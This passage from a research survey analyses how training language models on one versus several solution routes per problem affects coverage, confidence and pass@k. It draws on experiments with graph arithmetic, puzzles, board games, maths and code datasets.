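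Results also depend on whether the training graphs are reused. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas two other groups generated fresh graphs for every batch. Those groups' methods had weaker scores in the paper's own tests, which the paper attributes to this difference. That fits the account based on memorisation and accidental cues, because neither helps a model with a graph it sees only once.

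### Sampling repeatedly at a branch point

Nguyen and colleagues turned the path-star task into arithmetic and measured results over many attempts. The problems resemble the earlier one about n, l, j and x, but each of the two chains has length 10. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 problems for 16 epochs and tested them on another 1,000.

The solutions were written as either forward or reverse traces. A forward trace starts at the root, the variable on which both chains depend, and computes values until it reaches the target, so its first step is a branch point. A reverse trace starts at the target and substitutes definitions until it reaches the root. For example, if s = p + 11 and p = l + 7, then s = l + 18. Each variable has only one definition, so the writer of a reverse trace never has to choose between steps.

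With reverse traces, both models quickly reached near-perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward traces, pass@1 improved steadily, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell, more steeply for larger k.

Nguyen and colleagues cut the forward trace off at the branch point, just before the first variable name, and measured the probability of the name that came next. This confidence rose sharply over the epochs, and by the last epoch it was high whether the model chose the right chain or the wrong one.

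That result helps to settle whether the models had only memorised, a question that single-answer accuracy left open. They were confident in their choices on new problems, including ones they got wrong, whereas memorisation alone would have left them unsure. The result also shows that pretrained language models undergo a similar growth in confidence to the one derived for linear models, after only 16 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning.

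Next, Nguyen and colleagues reordered the equations in the prompt, which leaves the mathematics the same. This could make the models switch to the other chain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on spurious cues such as equation order.

The test shows that something irrelevant affects the model's choice, but it is weaker evidence of how this sensitivity arose. A specific rule, such as "take the chain that comes first in the list", would predict which reorderings flip the choice and in which direction. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that language models are generally sensitive to small changes of wording. Running the same test on the model before fine-tuning, and on the model trained with reverse traces, would show how much of the sensitivity came from the branch points.

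A more direct test would plant a known cue for the route in the training problems and reverse it at test time. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on solution traces. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) comes closest, adding irrelevant tags to questions while training agents to use search and code tools.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning by fine-tuning models for one epoch on forward or reverse traces, then switching to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. Coverage shrank in the models that started with forward traces but not in those that started with reverse traces. They take this as a sign that the structure of the data matters as well as the training algorithm.

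The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model that works backwards soon solves nearly every problem on every attempt, which leaves reinforcement learning little to change. The result for forward traces is more informative. There the reward depends on choosing the right chain, yet coverage on the test problems still fell. For models this small, feedback on final answers was apparently not enough to teach the search reliably.

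### Missing reasons and missing computation

Forward and reverse traces differ in more than the branch point. Forward traces compute numbers, while reverse traces rewrite expressions and run in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a control that keeps the forward computation but puts a written selection reason before it. In their example, the reason for picking branch o is that s depends on p, l, m, f, g, v, w, k and o.

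| Measure | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 1 | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, epoch 16 | EvoLM-1B, epoch 1 | EvoLM-1B, epoch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Pass@2 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Pass@8 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Pass@32 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Coverage no longer fell, so the forward direction can't have been the cause. The remaining errors also look different, and seem to be occasional mistakes spread over many problems. If EvoLM-1B had always followed the wrong chain on a fifth of the problems and solved the rest every time, its pass@2 would have been 0.80, the same as its pass@1. If it had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its pass@2 would have been 0.96. The actual value was 0.94, close to the second figure.

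Nguyen and colleagues interpret the control as evidence that implicit decision points cause the collapse. That seems right but incomplete, because the written reason also carries out the search. It works backwards from the target, noting that the definition of s contains p, the definition of p contains l, and so on until it reaches o. Each item takes one lookup, and once the list is complete the model only has to copy its last item. The control thus provides the reversed path. Bachmann and Nagarajan had noted that the first step of the path-star task requires this path as an implicit chain of thought, and that the training data don't provide it before that step.

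So the experiment doesn't show whether coverage shrank because the reason was missing or because the computation was. Two variants, neither of which Nguyen and colleagues ran, could separate these explanations. The first would state a reason without doing the search, as in "I choose o because it leads to s". The second would list the dependencies without mentioning a choice. If the computation is what matters, coverage should shrink again in the first variant, because the model would have to produce the name o with no more help than before, and the second should protect coverage as well as the original control did.

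The prompt's format may also matter. The sample problem in Nguyen and colleagues' paper lists its equations in scrambled order and puts the question at the end. All of Frydenlund's left-to-right runs failed on that combination. Frydenlund's models were much smaller and had no pretraining, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a simple test, which is to keep the equations of each chain together and put the question first. The models might then learn to search even from forward traces, in which case the first step would no longer be a fork for them.

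Only one chain reaches the target, so this is a case of hidden search. When pass@k falls, the model has started to put most of its probability on one branch, sometimes the wrong one, rather than losing a valid route. The experiment gives good evidence that training on traces that skip the search causes this overconfidence. It can't show what happens at a free choice, where there is no single correct branch to compute.

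### Puzzles with several correct answers

Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) studied free choices directly in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*. They define one-of-many learning as a setting where the training data give each problem with some or all of its correct answers, and the learner needs to produce only one correct answer to a new problem. Their three tasks were Sudoku, Futoshiki (a number grid with "greater than" signs between some cells) and N-Queens, where the solver adds queens to a partly filled chessboard so that no queen attacks another.

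The experiments included three baselines. The naive baseline trains on every listed answer. The random baseline trains on one arbitrarily chosen answer per puzzle, which stays fixed throughout training. The unique baseline drops every puzzle that has more than one answer. The experiments also included methods that choose a training answer as learning proceeds. The table shows accuracy on test puzzles with several correct answers, any of which is accepted.

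| Training answer for puzzles with several | N-Queens | Futoshiki | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every listed answer (naive) | 55.3% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| One arbitrary answer (random) | 61.1% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| None, puzzles left out (unique) | 66.9% | 19.1% | 66.4% |
| Listed answer closest to the network's output | 77.2% | 70.4% | 76.9% |
| Listed answer picked by a second, trained network | 79.7% | 71.6% | 81.7% |

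On Sudoku puzzles with several valid answers, training on one arbitrary answer per puzzle was far worse than leaving those puzzles out of training. In all three tasks, it also slightly lowered accuracy on puzzles with a single answer, compared with the unique baseline.

The naive baseline did poorly because of a limitation that language models don't share, so its result doesn't show that within-problem variety would hurt them. These networks fill in all the cells at once, each independently of the others. Suppose a puzzle has two cells and two correct answers, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The lowest loss comes from giving 0 and 1 equal probability in each cell, and a network that samples from those probabilities writes (0, 0) or (1, 1) half the time. A language model writes the second cell after seeing the first, so it can give each correct answer a probability of one half and never mix them. Nandwani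 and colleagues note that models that write in sequence may be able to do this, but don't study them.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024) ran into the same limitation with graph algorithms. They ran each algorithm 20 times with random tie-breaking and trained a network to predict how often each node had each possible parent. For shortest paths on 16-node graphs, at least 90% of the solutions they sampled from the network were valid. For depth-first search, which visits a graph by following each path as far as it goes, the better of their two main sampling methods gave valid solutions only 14% of the time. Sampling from the true frequencies raised this only to 18%. The main problem was therefore averaging several correct trees node by node, which discards the information about which parents belong together.

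Daimi (2026), in *Proximal Targets*, separates having a single training answer from having an arbitrary one, which the random baseline combines. The networks are again small, with 1.7 million parameters. They start from a random or blank draft of a Sudoku grid and revise it eight times. A network trained on one stored answer per puzzle solved 96.3% of the test puzzles with one answer, but only 2.5% of those with 2 to 64 answers. On one puzzle with nine correct answers, eight different starting drafts all ended in the same invalid grid, which mixed several answers.

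Neither making the network four times larger (2.4%) nor picking a fresh random answer at every revision (3.2%) helped. Daimi proves that when the puzzle gives no information about which answer the data contain, no network, however large, can get the loss below a certain floor. This floor averages 35.5 bits per puzzle on the test puzzles with several answers, and the trained networks ended between 42.7 and 46.1 bits.

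Daimi then replaced the stored answer with the first answer that a fixed solver finds. Training still showed one answer per puzzle, but the puzzle now determined which one. Accuracy rose from 2.5% to 51.3% overall, and from 0% to 37.3% on puzzles with more than 10,000 answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that selecting answers unpredictably does damage beyond that of showing only one answer.

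A consistent rule must also be learnable. The network trained on the solver's answers solved 83% of the puzzles with two to four answers, but only 35% of those with 17 or more. Its loss stayed at 32.7 bits, whereas perfect imitation of the solver would have given a loss of zero. This suggests that, for solution traces, a consistent selection rule helps only as far as the student can learn it.

Training worked best when the target answer depended on the network's current draft. When the target was always the correct answer nearest to the draft, the network solved 98.8% of the puzzles. Choosing the correct answer nearest to the network's output instead gave almost the same accuracy, 98.3%, but much less variety. Over 20 starts, the network trained on the answer nearest to its draft found 53.6% of each puzzle's answers on average, while the other found 14.7%.

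Daimi also varied how many answers per puzzle the training data listed:

| Answers listed per training puzzle | Puzzles with several answers solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 27.7% |
| 5 | 75.9% |
| All | 98.8% |

The multi-answer puzzles in the test set had 22.6 answers on average, so five is a small share. A partial list helps a lot but brings back some of the original problem, because the choice of which answers to leave out is arbitrary. Using a checker to accept any draft that obeys the rules, listed or not, raised the result for two listed answers from 27.7% to 77.0%, which made up for most of what the list lacked.

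On N-Queens, Daimi held out whole families of solutions from training, each made up of the rotations and reflections of one arrangement. The network solved 99.9% of puzzles whose solutions belonged to families seen in training, but only 2.7% of those that needed a solution from a held-out family.

When the data are arbitrary, these networks blend answers into an invalid one, whereas a language model can avoid blending but give the same answer every time. The puzzle results therefore support the claim that arbitrary targets are harmful, but provide little evidence about coverage in models that generate one token at a time.

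### One optimal move or all of them

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tests a language model on board games in which a position often has several optimal moves. The games are tic-tac-toe and three variants: one on a larger grid, one on the corners of two joined cubes, and one on a five-by-five board where four cells in a square win. A solver lists the optimal moves in each position, with a limited search depth on the five-by-five board.

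They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on two kinds of data with the same positions and the same number of rows. If a position has three optimal moves, the first kind repeats one of them three times, and the second includes each of them once. Each kind also came in a version with a reasoning trace that evaluates every legal move and ends with the set of optimal ones. For the evaluation, they used 200 positions per game, half from the training data and half new, and sampled eight moves in each position.

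A better player concentrates on fewer moves, so some loss of variety is unavoidable. Sha and colleagues work out how much. Take a position with n legal moves, k of them optimal, and a model that plays an optimal move with probability p. Its moves are as varied as possible when it spreads p evenly over the optimal moves and the rest evenly over the others. The entropy in bits is then

H = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

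where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With seven legal moves and three optimal ones, a random player has an entropy of log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. A player that is right 90% of the time can still have 2.10 bits, and a perfect player 1.58. Perfect play therefore costs at least 1.23 bits compared with random play. A model that always plays the one recorded move loses all 2.81.

The entropy of models trained on one move per position fell well below this ceiling, mostly in the first few epochs, before the models became accurate. With reasoning traces, it ended close to zero. Models trained on all optimal moves stayed nearer the ceiling throughout. Estimating entropy from eight samples tends to understate it, which accounts for a small part of the measured gap. For three equally likely moves, the shortfall is roughly 0.2 bits, far too little to explain a drop to zero.

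When answering directly, without reasoning, models trained on all optimal moves were more varied but often less accurate than models trained on a single move. With reasoning traces, they matched the single-move models' accuracy on training positions, remained competitive on new ones, and kept much more of their variety.

This combination helps to separate hidden search from free choice. Working out which moves are optimal is a search, and the reasoning trace includes this search. Picking one of the optimal moves is a free choice, but this is apparent only from the data with several moves. The model trained on reasoning traces with a single move still ended up playing almost deterministically, even though the traces included the whole search. Writing out the search was enough to protect coverage in the graph experiment of Nguyen and colleagues, because no choice remained once the search was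 complete, but it evidently isn't enough when a choice does remain.

The study is weaker as a test of spurious cues because the recorded move was always the first optimal move in the solver's list, a fixed rule that a model might be able to learn. If the reasoning traces list the optimal moves in the solver's order, the rule is as simple as "play the first move on the list". A model that has learned this rule should have zero entropy on new positions while imitating its data correctly. To test the claim about cues, the experimenters would have to pick the recorded move at random in each position and check whether the model still commits to one move on new boards. With the existing data, they could at least check how often the model's move in a new position is the first in the solver's list.

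Raising the temperature did little to restore variety after fine-tuning. Going from a temperature of 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of the model's play by 0.727 before fine-tuning, but by only 0.088 after fine-tuning on single moves. A further rise to 1.3 added 0.481 before fine-tuning and 0.059 after. These small increases after fine-tuning are what one would expect from a model that gives nearly all its probability to one move.

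Some of the narrowing occurred without fine-tuning. Switching the original Qwen3-8B from direct answers to reasoning considerably reduced the variety of its moves, and its accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and reinforces it while reasoning. Optimising the prompt also reduced variety. Against a simple rule-based opponent, the original model played 96 different games out of 200. With the best prompt found by an automatic optimiser, it played stronger moves but only 6 different games.

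## One solution to many problems, or several solutions to fewer

In the board games that Sha and colleagues used, a solver could list every optimal move. Solution traces take more resources to produce. A developer with a budget of 100,000 traces can collect one for each of 100,000 problems or four for each of 25,000. One argument for collecting several per problem is that when a problem appears with both routes, a spurious cue no longer lowers the training loss on it. The drawback is that the model sees fewer problems.

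### Words or code

Nguyen and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to compare variety across problems with variety within each problem. They built two training sets from the two public datasets mentioned earlier. In each set, half the solutions were in words and half were in Python code written by Mixtral-8x7B. Each problem in the across-problem set had solutions in only one format, while each problem in the within-problem set had both. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B and two EvoLM models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and sampled 64 solutions to each test question at a temperature of 1.

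When the variety was across problems, pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@k at larger k rose at first and then fell sharply. When the variety was within problems, pass@k stayed nearly level, with a small drop at large k. Some drop is to be expected, since showing both formats helps preserve diversity only in the first choice in a solution, not in later ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the share of answers to each question that used code. After training on the across-problem set, the questions increasingly split into two groups, those the model almost always answered in code and those it almost always answered in words. After training on the within-problem set, the model still used both code and words for most questions. Results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model.

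We would expect this split from a learned cue, but not from memorisation or a general preference for one format. It is therefore better evidence for the claim about cues than the graph experiment, and it comes from real maths problems. It doesn't identify the cue, but one could look for it by predicting the model's format from the words of the question, then checking whether the same words went with that format in the training data.

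It is less clear how much of the lost coverage the split explains. Words and code can each solve most GSM8K problems, so a model that commits to one format may often lose no coverage. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often the other format would have succeeded where the chosen one failed. The model's confidence can also grow within a format, which would lower pass@k too.

The two training sets may also differ in size. Nguyen and colleagues give the ratio of words to code but not the number of problems or traces in either set. If the across-problem set has one trace per problem, matching the number of problems would give the within-problem set twice as many traces, and matching the number of traces would give it half as many problems.

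If the within-problem set had half as many problems, its result would be more impressive, because fewer problems would be a handicap. If it instead had twice as many traces, that could explain some of the difference in pass@k. The extra traces seem less likely to explain the difference in formats, because they also mean more training steps per epoch, which should, if anything, make the model more confident. A clean comparison would give each problem in the across-problem set two different traces in the same format. Both sets would then have the same problems and the same number of traces, and would differ only in whether the second trace shows another route.

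### A step-level measure of difference

Words and code are easy to tell apart, but most routes aren't, so a developer who wants several routes per problem needs a way to find them. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, compare solutions step by step. A language model first summarises each solution in three to five steps, which describe the method and leave out the particular numbers. An embedding model turns each step into a vector. For each step of the solution with fewer steps, Ju and colleagues find the closest step anywhere in the other solution, and then average the distances:

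D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

Here a₁ to aₘ are the step vectors of the shorter solution, the bⱼ are those of the longer one, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Two steps whose vectors point in the same direction therefore have a distance of 0. Only the shorter solution's steps need a match, so a more detailed account of the same method gets a low score. But a long solution that tries two methods can also get a low score against a solution that uses just one of them.

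One of their examples asks for the constant term of (x² + 2x + 1)(x² − 3x − 2) + (x² + 4x + 3)(x² − 2x − 1). One solution multiplies everything out, while another multiplies only the constant terms, which gives 1·(−2) + 3·(−1) = −5. The embeddings of the two full texts are 0.015 apart, at the 44th percentile of the pairs they measured. The step-level score is 0.259, at the 87th percentile.

The score still depends partly on how a solution describes itself. It is even higher, at 0.274, for two solutions to a problem about the equation ax = x³ + 1. One solution looks for the critical point of (x³ + 1)/x, and the other for a line y = ax that touches the curve y = x³ + 1, but both calculations come down to x³ = 1/2. (The problem is also faulty. It asks for the largest a for which the equation has a real solution, and a cubic equation always has one.)

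To test the measure, Ju and colleagues used it to pick the most different pair of solutions for each of 100 problems, then had a language model judge whether the two strategies differed. The model judged them different in 53% of these pairs, compared with 48% of pairs picked by embedding whole summaries, 40% of those picked by embedding the full texts, and 27% of those picked at random.

However, the judge makes many mistakes. On 100 pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 82% of the pairs with different strategies, but also wrongly classified 26% of the pairs with the same strategy as different. If its error rates were the same in the main test, only about 2% of the random pairs really differed in strategy, compared with about 48% of the pairs chosen using the step-level score. These rough estimates from small samples suggest that two random solutions from the same teacher rarely take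 different routes. Among problems with at least 10 solutions each, a language model found just one strategy for 58% of the problems.

### Three hundred traces

Ju and colleagues drew their problems from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset that Guha, Marten and colleagues describe in *OpenThoughts* (2025). The dataset has 16 long solutions to each of 53,125 maths problems. Ju and colleagues filtered a sample of 10,000 problems down to about 1,600, selected the 100 whose solutions differed most by the step-level score, and took three dissimilar solutions to each. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on these 300 traces for 12 epochs. The baseline used 300 random problems with one random solution each.

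The table gives pass@1 and pass@16 percentages on three benchmarks: the 2024 AIME (an American school competition), the hardest level of the MATH-500 problem set, and a set of olympiad problems.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500, level 5 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, 1 random solution | 14.2 / 30.8 | 49.3 / 77.4 | 42.4 / 66.6 |
| 100 random problems, 3 random solutions | 9.2 / 33.3 | 49.1 / 77.2 | 40.1 / 67.4 |
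| 100 selected problems, 3 selected solutions | 14.2 / 35.8 | 52.6 / 79.3 | 41.9 / 68.1 |

The selected set beats the baseline by an average of 2.8 points at pass@16, with little consistent difference at pass@1. The effect is small, since AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the largest gain, 5 points, equals one and a half problems. The direction was the same for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so chance is a less likely explanation.

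Using three random solutions per problem helped less. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it lowered pass@1 on all three benchmarks but raised pass@16 on two of them. On Qwen2.5-3B, it raised both scores on all three benchmarks, with gains of 0.6 to 2.5 points at pass@16.

The selected set in the table differs from the baseline in its problems as well as its solutions, so its advantage can't be attributed solely to having three different routes. The choice of problems seems to matter more. Ju and colleagues found that, compared with training on random problems with three random solutions each, selecting only the solutions raised pass@16 on MATH-500 by 0.2 points, selecting only the problems raised it by 1.1, and selecting both raised it by 2.1. With random problems and selected solutions, pass@16 was 77.43%, the same as for 300 problems with one solution each.

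The comparison lacks a set of 300 problems selected by the same score, with one solution each. Problems that allow several routes might be better training problems, perhaps because they are richer or less routine. In that case, some of the gain would remain even with only one solution per problem.

Adding more solutions per problem stopped helping after three. With the total held at 300 traces, pass@16 on MATH-500 was 78.0% with two selected solutions per problem, 79.3% with three, 79.1% with four and 78.5% with five. Ju and colleagues also trained on all 16 solutions to 225 problems for a single epoch, which took the same number of training steps, and pass@16 was 77.8%.

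Training on the selected set hardly made the model's own solutions more varied. On problems that the model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average step-level distance between correct solutions was 15.8 after training on the selected set and 15.2 after training on the baseline (Ju and colleagues multiply the score by 100 here). On problems that it solved almost every time, the distances were 12.6 and 13.3, respectively. They interpret this as a useful adjustment, with more exploration on harder problems, but this seems speculative because the differences are small.

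A larger run used 3,000 traces for one epoch. Training on 1,000 selected problems with three solutions each gave an average pass@16 about 2.6 points higher than training on 3,000 problems with one solution each. The 3,000-problem baseline is harder to interpret because the filtered pool held only about 1,600 problems, so at least some must have come from outside it, perhaps with less filtering.

The advantage also remained after reinforcement learning. Ju and colleagues trained both 300-trace models further on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and the model first trained on the selected set stayed ahead on all three benchmarks at every k they measured. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 was 61.2%, compared with 56.7% for the other model.

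### Tens of thousands of traces

With much larger budgets, adding new problems has worked better than adding solutions, at least when the model gets one attempt per problem. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model on synthetic competitive-programming tasks for eight epochs. They held the total at 64,000 traces and tested on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. Training on 64,000 tasks with one solution each gave the best result, followed by 16,000 tasks with four solutions each and then 8,000 tasks with eight. They conclude that training on a broader range of algorithms helps a model generalise more than training on variations of the same task.

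That ranking uses accuracy averaged over eight attempts, which estimates pass@1. For a budget of 200,000 traces, they also give pass@8:

| Training set | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@1 on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tasks, 1 solution | 60.3% | 77.0% | 37.8% |
| 25,000 tasks, 8 solutions | 52.5% | 74.9% | 27.7% |

The gap shrinks from 7.8 points with one attempt to 2.1 with eight. This is consistent with extra solutions preserving some variety while extra tasks teach more skills. It isn't strong evidence, because a model that fails more often on its first attempt also has more to gain from the next seven. Wu and colleagues don't report results for these two models at k = 64 or 256, which would show whether the curves cross.

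Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, reached the same ranking for maths and programming together. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer up to 383,000 different prompts, and built seven training sets of between 36,000 and 2.2 million traces. Adding responses per prompt improved accuracy, but adding prompts improved it more. With every training set, accuracy improved up to the fifth epoch and levelled off by the sixth, and they suggest that some overfitting helps. But average accuracy can rise while coverage falls, as happened in the words-or-code experiment.

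A developer who can't add problems may still benefit from adding solutions. Guha and colleagues conclude that sampling several answers per question from a teacher model can enlarge a data source at least 16-fold, and that the larger scale brings significant gains. Their comparison is between a larger dataset and a smaller one, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a new problem is worth more than another solution.

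They also found that using more varied problems doesn't always help. In tests with 31,600 examples per training set, taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing 8 or 16. The advantage of new tasks in the X-Coder experiments may therefore depend on the new tasks being about as good as the old ones. They probably were, because Wu and colleagues generated all their tasks with one pipeline.

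### Fifty examples, and problems the model cannot solve

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on only 50 traces from a reasoning model. They trained for 50 steps, using all 50 traces at each step, and tested the model on 256 competition problems.

| Training set | Pass@1 | Majority vote of 64 attempts |
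|---|---|---|
| 50 problems, 1 solution | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 25 problems, 2 solutions | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| 10 problems, 5 solutions | 21.2% | 33.2% |

The majority-vote scores differ by a single problem. Du and colleagues conclude that good demonstrations of reasoning matter more than the diversity of the problems.

This is a weak test of route variety, though. Fifty traces with wrong final answers worked just as well (21.2% and 33.6%), so the training probably taught the model to write long, exploratory solutions, and the choice of routes probably mattered little. Du and colleagues also got their extra solutions by resampling the same model, without checking that the routes differed. A majority vote doesn't measure coverage either, because a correct answer that appears in 3 of 64 attempts counts towards pass@64 but usually loses the vote.

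There is a different case for repeating problems when the model can't solve them at all. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing if all of them fail or all of them succeed. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) give the probability that a group of N attempts contains both outcomes as

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With p = 0.1% and N = 16, this is only 1.6%. Their remedy is to fine-tune on more solutions to the same problem until p is high enough for reinforcement learning to work, and to use larger groups for harder problems.

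In one demonstration, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed all 4,096 attempts at a 2025 AIME problem. After fine-tuning on 50 solutions from a stronger model, it succeeded in 7 of 512 attempts. At that rate, a group of 512 attempts almost always contains at least one success. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on the problem to 80%. The model could then sometimes solve variants of the problem with different values that it hadn't trained on, so it hadn't just memorised the answer.

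Chen and colleagues then compared extra solutions with extra problems. Training on several solutions to each of 90 problems raised pass@1 to 11.5%, while training on one solution to each of 1,800 problems raised it only to 3.8%. But they measured both figures on problems from the training sets, and a model that has studied a problem many times should do better on it than one that has seen it once. The result therefore shows that repetition helps a model learn particular hard problems, but not whether it helps with new ones.

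On new problems, the results after SFT were mixed. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 30,000 traces for 4,700 problems in combinatorics and probability, and compared it with one trained on 32,000 problems with one trace each. The model with several solutions per problem did better on two of five test sets, scoring 23.2% against 17.9% on a selection from MATH-500 and 4.3% against 2.5% on problems from the same source as the training data. It did slightly worse on the other three. On the MATH-500 selection, neither model matched the 24.7% the original model scored before fine-tuning.

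The gap was much larger after reinforcement learning. The full method reached 40.7% on the MATH-500 selection, while GRPO applied to the single-solution model reached 16.7%. The full method also varied the number of attempts per problem and merged several separate training runs, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra solutions alone.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Training sets | Task | Metric | Better result |
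|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One format per problem, or both; sizes not reported | School maths | Pass@k at large k | Both formats per problem |
| Ju and colleagues | 300×1 or 100×3, selected for difference | Competition maths | Pass@16 | 100×3, by 2.8 points on average |
| Ju and colleagues | 300×1 or 100×3, random | Competition maths | Pass@16 | 100×3, by 1.0 point on average |
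| Wu and colleagues | 64,000×1, 16,000×4 or 8,000×8 | Programming | Pass@1 | 64,000×1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 200,000×1 or 25,000×8 | Programming | Pass@1 and pass@8 | 200,000×1, by 7.8 and 2.1 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 36,000 to 2.2 million traces; total not fixed | Maths and programming | Pass@1 | More prompts |
| Guha and colleagues | Up to 16 or more answers per question; total not fixed | Maths, programming and science | Average accuracy | More answers, as a way to add data |
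| Du and colleagues | 50×1, 25×2 or 10×5 | Competition maths | Pass@1 and majority vote | No clear difference |
| Chen and colleagues | 32,000×1, or 30,000 traces for 4,700 problems | Combinatorics and probability | Pass@1 after SFT | Mixed |

(In the table, 100×3 means 100 problems with three solutions each.)

The studies disagree partly because of the metric. New problems have their clearest advantage at pass@1, while several solutions per problem do better at larger k. In both the second X-Coder comparison and the random sets of Ju and colleagues, results shift toward several solutions as k grows, although new tasks are still ahead at k = 8 in X-Coder. No study in the table combines a large, fixed budget with a large k, where the two effects would compete most directly.

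Another part comes from what each study counts as a further solution. Nguyen and colleagues guaranteed a second route by using two formats, and Ju and colleagues searched for one. The other studies mostly took further samples from one or two teachers. If such samples rarely differ in route, as the judge's results suggest, then four solutions to a problem often follow the same route in different words. They don't remove a spurious cue, because the cue still predicts the route of all four. So the X-Coder result is good evidence that new tasks are worth more than resampled solutions, but much weaker evidence about solutions that take different routes.

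How much the student still has to learn probably matters too, because a model with less to gain from new problems loses less when it trains on fewer of them. Wu and colleagues started with a model that scored 17.5% on LiveCodeBench and raised it to 60.3%, so it could learn something from each new task. Qwen3-4B-Base already had a pass@16 of 75.0% on the hardest MATH-500 problems before fine-tuning, and none of the sets of 300 traces raised this by more than about 5 points.

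The number of epochs explains less than the theory might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues found that the gap between the two arrangements grew during training, which fits the idea that a cue becomes harmful as the model grows more confident. But Ju and colleagues found much the same advantage after one epoch on 3,000 traces as after 12 epochs on 300. A model that sees each trace once has little opportunity to memorise it, so this advantage may have more to do with the choice of problems.

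A developer also doesn't have to choose between one solution for every problem and several for every problem. Suppose that 1,000 traces cover 900 problems, of which 800 have one trace and 100 have one trace for each of two routes. Suppose also that a cue applies equally to all 900 problems and matches the recorded route wherever there is only one. If the model gives probability p to the cued route, its average loss per choice is

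−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.9. In the earlier idealised example, a model with that confidence still solved nearly every problem within 64 attempts, while one with a confidence of 0.99 solved only 89.5%. Giving every problem both routes would lower the best p to 0.5, but would leave room for only 500 problems. The calculation fails if the model can tell which problems have two recorded routes, since it could then stay uncertain on those and follow the cue with full confidence everywhere else. None of the studies in the table tested a mixture like this.

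## Which correct solutions to train on

A teacher model can usually write more correct traces than a developer wants to use. Developers commonly sample several attempts per problem, discard those with wrong answers and keep some of the rest. Comparing training sets with the same problems and the same number of traces largely removes the trade-off between new problems and extra solutions, leaving the choice of correct traces as the main difference.

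### The most and least varied solutions to the same questions

In *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected at least ten correct solutions to each training question from several commercial models. They built one training set from each question's most dissimilar solutions and another from its most similar ones, then fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each set. The three tasks were competition maths, short Python functions and a maze. In the maze, a point moves right or up across a grid and must reach a target without touching certain positions, so most problems have many valid paths and nothing favours one over another.

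The table shows the varied set's lead over the similar set in percentage points, averaged over the four students. The last two columns show the lead after both models went through RLVR with an ordinary reward for correct answers.

| Task | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@10 after SFT | Pass@1 after RLVR | Pass@10 after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | −0.2 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Maths | 1.4 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
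| Python | 0.8 | 2.8 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

Across the twelve combinations of task and student, the varied set raised pass@10 by 6.2 points and pass@1 by only 0.65. This is roughly what we would expect if training on several routes keeps them available without making the model much better at any of them. Enlarging the maze sets from 1,000 to 4,000 traces widened the gap.

The maze result is the easiest to interpret because its distance measure compares routes directly, by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of moves into the other. For maths and Python, Li, Yang and colleagues measured distance with embeddings, but Lee and colleagues found that such measures often respond to phrasing. Picking dissimilar solutions from several commercial models also tends to mix those models' writing styles.

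Raising the sampling temperature could replace some of this variety. With Llama-3.2-1B trained on similar solutions, a temperature of 1.2 raised pass@10 in the maze from 35.2% to 41.7%, close to the 43.8% of the model trained on varied solutions. In maths, pass@10 rose only from 40.0% to 42.1%, compared with 48.6% for varied solutions. On the Python task, the higher temperature gave a higher pass@10 than training on varied solutions (53.0% against 51.0%) but a lower pass@1 (21.4% against 29.6%).

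### Selecting traces by their shape

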